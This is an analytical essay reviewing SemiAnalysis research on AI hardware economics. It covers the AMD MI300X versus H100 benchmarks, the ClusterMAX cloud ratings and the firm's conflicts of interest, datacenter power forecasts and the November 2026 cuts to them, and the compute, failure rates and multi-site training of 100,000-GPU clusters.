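The H100 figures are favorable to the chip because they come from Nvidia's own cluster and test scripts. Patel and Nishball estimate that pretraining Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, would cost $29.1 million at an MFU of 54%. Meta reported an MFU of 41% for the real run, at which it would cost about $38 million.

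Patel and Nishball had applied similar reasoning to inference. Their December 2023 report *Inference Race to the Bottom* examined companies that were cutting their prices for serving Mixtral, an open model from the French lab Mistral, possibly below cost. Their April 2024 analysis of Blackwell weighed Nvidia's claim of a thirtyfold gain in inference speed against what the chips would cost.

In *Groq Inference Tokenomics* (February 2024), Patel and Nishball asked what it cost the chip startup Groq to serve Mixtral. Groq's service was up to four times as fast as others, and it charged less than a third of Mistral's own price. That speed is expensive on GPUs. In a separate SemiAnalysis test, giving each user about ten times as many tokens per second cut a GPU's total output about thirtyfold.

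### AMD's MI300X

AMD's MI300X, launched in late 2023, has better specifications than the H100 and costs less to buy and to network. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 1,307 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, and it has 192 gigabytes of memory against 80. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months finding out how much of that advantage buyers could use in training.

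They began with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model, and used matrix sizes from Meta's Llama training. The MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second, or 47% of its peak. The H100 and H200 reached about 720 trillion, or 73%. The gap was wider with 8-bit numbers, where the MI300X reached 990 trillion and the Nvidia chips reached 1,280 trillion. The authors then trained three small models and four layers of a larger one on single servers. With AMD's publicly released software, the Nvidia chips were faster in every test. In a separate test on two servers, the H100 was 10% to 25% faster.

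Patel and colleagues mostly blamed AMD's software. PyTorch, the standard toolkit for training models, has two functions for multiplying matrices that should run equally fast. On AMD's chips, one was much slower for months because it called an older math library. AMD's engineers eventually built Patel's team a custom version of the software that took about five hours to compile, while Nvidia's worked from a single command. Patel's team concluded that the MI300X was cheaper to own but did less training per dollar, unless the buyer used unreleased software.

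A few days before publication, AMD asked SemiAnalysis to delay the article and test an unfinished development build. SemiAnalysis agreed, and with that build the MI300X beat both Nvidia chips on the two Llama tests using 16-bit numbers but still lost on the other two models. The article told readers to go by the public release because nearly everybody uses it. That was sound advice for someone buying chips that month, but the late result showed that the hardware could do much better.

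Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, contacted the firm within hours of publication. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) write in *AMD 2.0* that she went through the findings with them the next morning and acknowledged many gaps in AMD's software. Before the article, AMD had no MI300X chips in PyTorch's automated testing system. By April 2025 it had added them and was planning a cloud service for outside developers, which the authors credit to their own suggestion. They still thought AMD paid its software engineers too little and gave them too few GPUs. They forecast that AMD's next rack-sized system could compete with Nvidia's in the second half of 2026.

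AMD did better in inference, where *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, May 2025) reported that the winner varied by task. By July 2026, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, gave AMD "a great chance of success" if it could fix slow production of the new racks and a shortage of reliable GPU clusters for its own programmers. They added that their first article had given AMD a 0% chance of closing the gap, but that 2024 article said AMD had a chance to compete in training if it invested more in software. When SemiAnalysis reported that mass production of AMD's new chip had slipped to 2027, an AMD vice president replied "BS" and said it was on target for 2026, according to HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* (2026).

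### Rating the clouds while working for them

Two clouds that charge the same rent for the same chip can still differ in cost, because customers also pay for time lost to broken servers and slow networks. ClusterMAX, which SemiAnalysis launched with the March 2025 report on rents, rates clouds on this basis. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) describes the second round of ratings that November, which covered 84 providers, up from 26.

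The staff test each cloud for about five days and interview customers, more than 140 in that round. They assess ten areas, including security, storage, networking, reliability and price, then place the cloud in one of five tiers, from Platinum down to "not recommended". In one test, a standard 22-gigabyte software package took under ten seconds to download at CoreWeave and more than four minutes at many Bronze clouds.

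The ratings are relative, so a cloud can drop a tier without getting worse. Providers received the criteria in advance, and some installed basic scheduling software for the first time about a week before their test. The raters say they penalized long delays and tried to judge only what ordinary customers could already use.

The first ClusterMAX report stated that none of SemiAnalysis' income from clients depended on its ratings or comments. Only CoreWeave reached Platinum in both rounds, and Nebius was rated Gold in the second. Nebius has also paid SemiAnalysis to compare the cost of three kinds of work on different clouds, and advertises in *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* that it was the cheapest for all three. At equal GPU prices, Amazon was 9% more expensive than Nebius, and the Silver-tier clouds were 4% to 8% more expensive.

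In April 2026 the SemiAnalysis newsletter published a cost comparison of the same three kinds of work. The free part doesn't mention the commission. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) averages Nebius with two other clouds to represent the Gold tier. It finds that, at equal GPU prices, a large pretraining run costs 10% more on a typical hyperscaler than on Gold, and 15% more on a typical Silver cloud.

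Those gaps depend heavily on the assumptions. The authors assume that the Gold customer uses software that keeps a training run going when a server fails, while the Silver customer has to restart from a saved copy. Customers choose and license that software, so part of the 15% comes from the software rather than the cloud. The authors also assume that a hyperscaler's customer pays for a month of setup and tuning, and they call the engineering effort "a critical assumption". They released the calculator for free, so anyone can change these inputs. For simple inference, they found almost no difference between Gold and Silver at equal GPU prices.

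The statement of independence only rules out payment tied to ratings, so the commission doesn't contradict it. But the firm has many other dealings with the companies it rates. It helps neoclouds negotiate hardware purchases, and Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and three other clouds supplied the computing time for the AMD tests. Nishball and colleagues write that the firm has advised investors who put tens of billions of dollars into neoclouds. They also recommend ClusterMAX to lenders for judging risk, so a rating could affect whether a cloud can borrow. Anyone who wants to use the ratings commercially needs the firm's permission.

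None of this proves bias, and the firm has been harsh on powerful companies. It rated Google Bronze in the first round and published its criticism of AMD while AMD's engineers were helping with the tests. The rent figures involve a similar conflict of interest, because SemiAnalysis brokers some GPU rentals and uses those deals to check its survey. The survey covers more than 100 buyers and sellers and reports the middle half of their prices, so a few of the firm's own deals could not move the published range very far.

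## The size and power needs of training clusters, and how forecasters use the figures, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, Nishball and his colleagues shifted their focus from GPU supply to datacenters. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, published that March, Patel and colleagues expected chip production to improve during the year and argued that datacenter capacity had become the main limit on AI. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, ten times as much as an ordinary server. Most colocation sites could supply only about 12 kilowatts to each rack, so operators had to leave much of their floor space empty. Meta stopped work on planned datacenters to redesign them for AI.

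### Forecasting power from chip shipments

The March report estimates demand and supply separately. For demand, the authors multiply expected shipments of each type of AI chip by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For supply, they track more than 3,500 datacenters in North America, including some still under construction. They use regional totals from the firm Structure Research for the rest of the world and follow some large sites by satellite.

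SemiAnalysis measures datacenters by critical IT power, the electrical capacity available to computing, storage and network equipment. This excludes cooling and losses in the building. A cluster of 20,480 H100s, at 1,389 watts per GPU, needs 28.4 megawatts. To estimate the site's draw from the grid, SemiAnalysis assumes that the equipment uses 80% of that capacity on average and that the whole site uses 1.25 times as much power as the equipment (a PUE of 1.25). Because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the average draw is also 28.4 megawatts. The same assumptions make it easy to convert SemiAnalysis's gigawatts into the terawatt-hours that energy agencies use.

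SemiAnalysis forecast that the world's datacenters would need 96 gigawatts of critical IT power by 2026, up from 49 in 2023, and that AI would use about 40 of the 96. Capacity would grow 25% a year, up from 12% to 15% before. SemiAnalysis also expected datacenters to use 4.5% of the world's electricity generation by 2030.

Other forecasts at the time varied widely. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected AI datacenters to use 90 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of about 10 gigawatts. Patel and colleagues thought AI would pass that level by early 2025. They also rejected an older worst case in which datacenters would use 7,933 terawatt-hours, or 24% of world generation, by 2030. Those figures imply world generation of about 33,000 terawatt-hours, so the 4.5% forecast for 2030 equals an average of 170 gigawatts. Reaching that from 96 gigawatts in 2026 takes growth of only 15% a year,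 so the forecast seems to assume that the boom would soon slow to roughly its old pace.

SemiAnalysis was right about the IEA. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the installed power of Nvidia's AI chips alone at roughly 10 gigawatts by the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis's 96-gigawatt forecast looks too high as a forecast of what companies would build. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, October 2026) puts global datacenter capacity up to 2024 at about 50 gigawatts, whereas growth of 25% would have brought it to 61. Reaching 96 by the end of 2026 would have taken another 46 gigawatts in two years, and *Datacenters 2027* describes adding 50 gigawatts in 2027 as a big acceleration. But the 2024 forecast estimated how much power the chips would need, and SemiAnalysis expected construction to fall short, warning that datacenters would struggle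 to keep up.

### The forecasts for 2027 and 2028

*Datacenters 2027*, which Nishball did not co-write, forecasts that the world will add 50 gigawatts in 2027, up from SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast of 43. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter had shown the earlier number on a podcast, called it too aggressive and guessed 25. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues replied with pictures of 40 campuses that are due in 2027 and total over 24 gigawatts. Most are more than half finished. If those sites open on time, they alone will nearly reach Gerstner's total. The evidence for the other 26 gigawatts is mostly in SemiAnalysis's private datacenter model.

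TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) is more cautious. In April it counted over 200 gigawatts of announced capacity worldwide and expected a little over 100 to open within five years. SemiAnalysis expected nearly as much in the US alone in two years, forecasting 33.8 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 and 62.2 in 2028, according to *SemiAnalysis深度：11月选举如何影响算力增量？* (2026), an article on the US midterm elections from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Builders had already started on about three-quarters of the 2027 capacity. But 70% of the 2028 capacity was in 13 states that voted on November 3, and much of it depended on when Texas would resume issuing permits.

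Developers have asked to connect more than a terawatt of large projects to the US grid, most of them highly speculative. SemiAnalysis leaves out the least likely ones and puts many of the rest in 2028 or later, which is another reason the 2028 forecast was weaker.

SemiAnalysis then cut its forecasts on November 13, ten days after the election. It made the change in its paid model of AI chip shipments, so the public accounts are secondhand. The table combines spending figures from the anonymous investment newsletter 456X Semi-AI (*SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, 2026) with figures from EconoTimes (*SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026).

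| Year | New forecast of world spending on AI chips | Change from previous forecast | Change in forecast power draw of Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $627 billion | −19% | −14% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | −28% | −35% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | −41% | −50% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | −40% | −59% |

Both accounts cite slower revenue growth at the leading AI labs in the third quarter and greater caution among lenders and investors, especially about projects without a hyperscaler behind them. The election mattered less, though SemiAnalysis now expects delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

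The power forecast fell by about a third across all suppliers, but according to 456X Semi-AI, 60% of the reduction for 2030 comes from expecting future chips to use less power than SemiAnalysis had assumed. The forecast for the total area of AI silicon in 2030, which is a better guide to how much hardware factories will make, fell by only 15%.

The bottleneck SemiAnalysis identifies has also changed. In March 2024 it was datacenters. In October 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought memory and processor chips might become the bottleneck in 2027 or 2028, and in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel named ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, as the main limit by 2030. A month later, the main reasons for the cut were revenue and financing. Each claim could have been right at the time, since relieving one shortage exposes the next, but a long-range forecast that assumes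 a single bottleneck will probably go out of date quickly.

### A cluster of 100,000 H100s

By mid-2024, no company had trained a model with much more computing power than was used for GPT-4. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, thought this was why AI seemed to have stalled. OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI, and Meta were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, with the servers alone costing over $4 billion per cluster.

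An H100 uses 700 watts. The processors, network cards and power supplies in its server add 575 watts per GPU, and storage, switches and other shared equipment add about 10%. The total is 1,400 watts per GPU, or 140 megawatts for the cluster, which the authors round up to about 150. They put the cluster's yearly electricity use at 1.59 terawatt-hours, an average of 182 megawatts. This is consistent with a cluster that runs at full power all year with a PUE of about 1.2. Under the March report's assumptions, 150 megawatts of capacity would use 1.31 terawatt-hours a year.

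No single datacenter building had 150 megawatts to spare for a new cluster, so these clusters fill several buildings on a campus. Spreading the GPUs out makes them more expensive to connect. The cheapest optical links reach about 50 meters, links of up to 2 kilometers can cost 2.5 times as much, and longer ones cost more than ten times as much. Companies therefore build "islands" of GPUs, with fast links inside each island and slower links between them.

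The training capacity follows from the number of chips:

- At about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each in 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of 1.98 × 10²⁰.
- An MFU of 35% leaves 6.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second of useful work.
- A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about 28 times the 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the authors estimate for GPT-4, and the cluster could repeat the GPT-4 run in about four days. The total is close to a best case, because they describe 35% as the highest MFU that labs were reaching with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers and their best MFU of 40%, the same run would reach only 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Still, the estimate was a good guide to the next generation of models. Epoch AI later named the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest so far, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

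### Failures and recovery

A training run on this scale breaks down often. If each network link lasts five years on average, and links fail independently at a steady rate, the average wait for the first failure among 100,000 links is five years (2,628,000 minutes) divided by 100,000, or 26.28 minutes. The cluster would have about 55 link failures a day. Microsoft and OpenAI used a network module that halves the number of these links. With half as many links, the average wait would rise to 42 minutes even if each link lasted only four years.

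The steady rate is a simplification. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, explain that hardware fails most often when it is new and when it wears out. A new cluster could therefore fail more often than once every 26 minutes, unless the operator has already run the equipment hard to weed out weak parts.

Labs usually protect against failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the state of its training. Patel and Nishball assume that a lab saves one every 100 steps and that each step takes two seconds. A failure just before the next save would lose 99 steps on all 100,000 GPUs, or 229 GPU-days. Saving more often would reduce the loss, but the cluster has to pause for every save.

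Large clusters hold several identical copies of the model because different groups of GPUs work on different data, so a spare server can copy what it needs from a working GPU's memory. Moving 80 gigabytes over a 400-gigabit link takes 1.6 seconds, or 1.85 GPU-days across the cluster, and the run loses at most one step, or 2.3 GPU-days. The total loss is about 4 GPU-days instead of as many as 229. According to the authors, most leading labs already recovered this way, while many smaller firms still restarted from checkpoints because it was simpler.

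They also state that without this method, a 100,000-GPU cluster would spend more time restarting than training. An average failure would waste about 50 steps, or 100 seconds in every 26 minutes, which is only around 6% of the time. For the claim to hold, reloading the model and restarting the job would have to take about 25 minutes after each failure.

### Training across several datacenters

In their September 2024 report on multi-datacenter training, Patel and colleagues expected the same shortage of large sites to lead labs to link several campuses. Builders need permits, construction takes time, and few places can supply hundreds of megawatts. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across more than one datacenter and was upgrading the fiber between four sites in Iowa and Nebraska, which the authors expected to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft planned to go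 further and link very large campuses across the country.

In ordinary training, each group of GPUs processes part of a batch of data and calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every parameter. The groups then average their gradients and make the same update before starting the next batch. Every group has to wait for the slowest chip, so one GPU running 10% slow can slow the whole run by 10%. In one ByteDance run, model FLOPs utilization (MFU) fell from 40% to 30% as more chips became slightly slower.

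Patel and colleagues describe two ways to wait less often. First, buildings on one campus can average their gradients often, campuses in the same region less often, and distant regions least often. Second, campuses of different sizes can take batches in proportion to their GPU counts. A campus with 75,000 GPUs can take a batch three-quarters as large as one with 100,000, and its gradient then gets three-quarters as much weight.

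The second way is asynchronous training, in which each copy of the model trains by itself for a few steps, then exchanges updates with central servers that hold the master version. The authors expected the industry to move in this direction. They admitted that a simple version would probably have trouble converging on good parameters, but they trusted OpenAI to solve the problem.

A model with 100 trillion parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 400 terabytes. Patel and colleagues calculate that sending it would take 0.64 seconds at 5 petabits per second, the speed they expected between campuses in one region. They expected 1 petabit per second between regions, so the same transfer would take 3.2 seconds. They also thought standard synchronous training would struggle with latency across the US, because a signal needs 43 milliseconds to cross the country and return.

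Epoch AI's calculation suggests that latency is the smaller problem. Epoch AI modeled a 10-gigawatt run that trains a 72-trillion-parameter model at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each batch takes about five seconds to process because it is so large. Averaging the gradients after each batch takes about 220 milliseconds, only 24 of them due to distance, so the run slows by less than 5%. Averaging them this quickly requires links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters.

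Epoch AI thinks distributed training is feasible but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A single campus has fewer links that can fail, needs permits from fewer authorities, and can run any future training method that needs more communication. The main advantage of using several sites is that power is easier to find in smaller amounts. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months.

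Labs' training practices since then fit Epoch AI's prediction better. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings that were close together. Nvidia tested training between two datacenters 1,000 kilometers apart, but with a model of 340 billion parameters, far smaller than those discussed in these reports. Microsoft plans a network of distant sites. In October 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues credited huge individual campuses in Texas, Indiana and Georgia with producing models like OpenAI's GPT-6. Labs say little about how they train, so these models could have been trained across campuses, but the account isn't evidence of the cross-country runs predicted in the 2024 report.

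### How forecasters use the figures

AI forecasters often need to estimate how much training a given power supply allows. Epoch AI's scenario multiplies the number of chips the power can support by their peak speed, an MFU and a length of time, as Patel and Nishball did. Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which at an MFU of 30% could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is 67 times the power of the 100,000-H100 cluster and about 83 times the training. The arithmetic is fairly safe, but it is uncertain when anyone will have ten gigawatts for one run. Epoch AI's projection of about 2030 extends a trend in cluster size that slower revenue growth and tighter financing could interrupt.

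Journalists also use the data. The New York Times relied on estimates from Epoch AI, Cleanview and SemiAnalysis, according to a passage reproduced in the newsletter *Weekly*. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both study satellite images, so each can partly check the other's estimates for individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, which would need about 280 megawatts if the chips were H100s and less if they were more efficient. That is plausible for one of the four campuses from which SemiAnalysis expected a combined gigawatt. Satellite images can confirm that a company has built a site and roughly how much power it can use, but they are much less useful for checking forecasts of chip sales or what the GPUs are doing.

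Agreement between news reports is weaker evidence, because they often repeat one estimate. The accounts of the November cut all trace back to a single SemiAnalysis model, and some details changed in the retelling. In a Chinese newswire story about a possible chip surplus, *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象*, 马 (2026) reports that chip shipments will fall 17% between 2026 and 2030. 456X Semi-AI instead describes the 17% as a cut from the previous forecast of silicon area. The newswire story also warns of a 66% drop in demand for Nvidia's chips, but EconoTimes gives 66% as the cut to the forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue in 2030. Even after the cut, SemiAnalysis expects the world to spend more than twice as much on AI chips in 2030 as in 2026.
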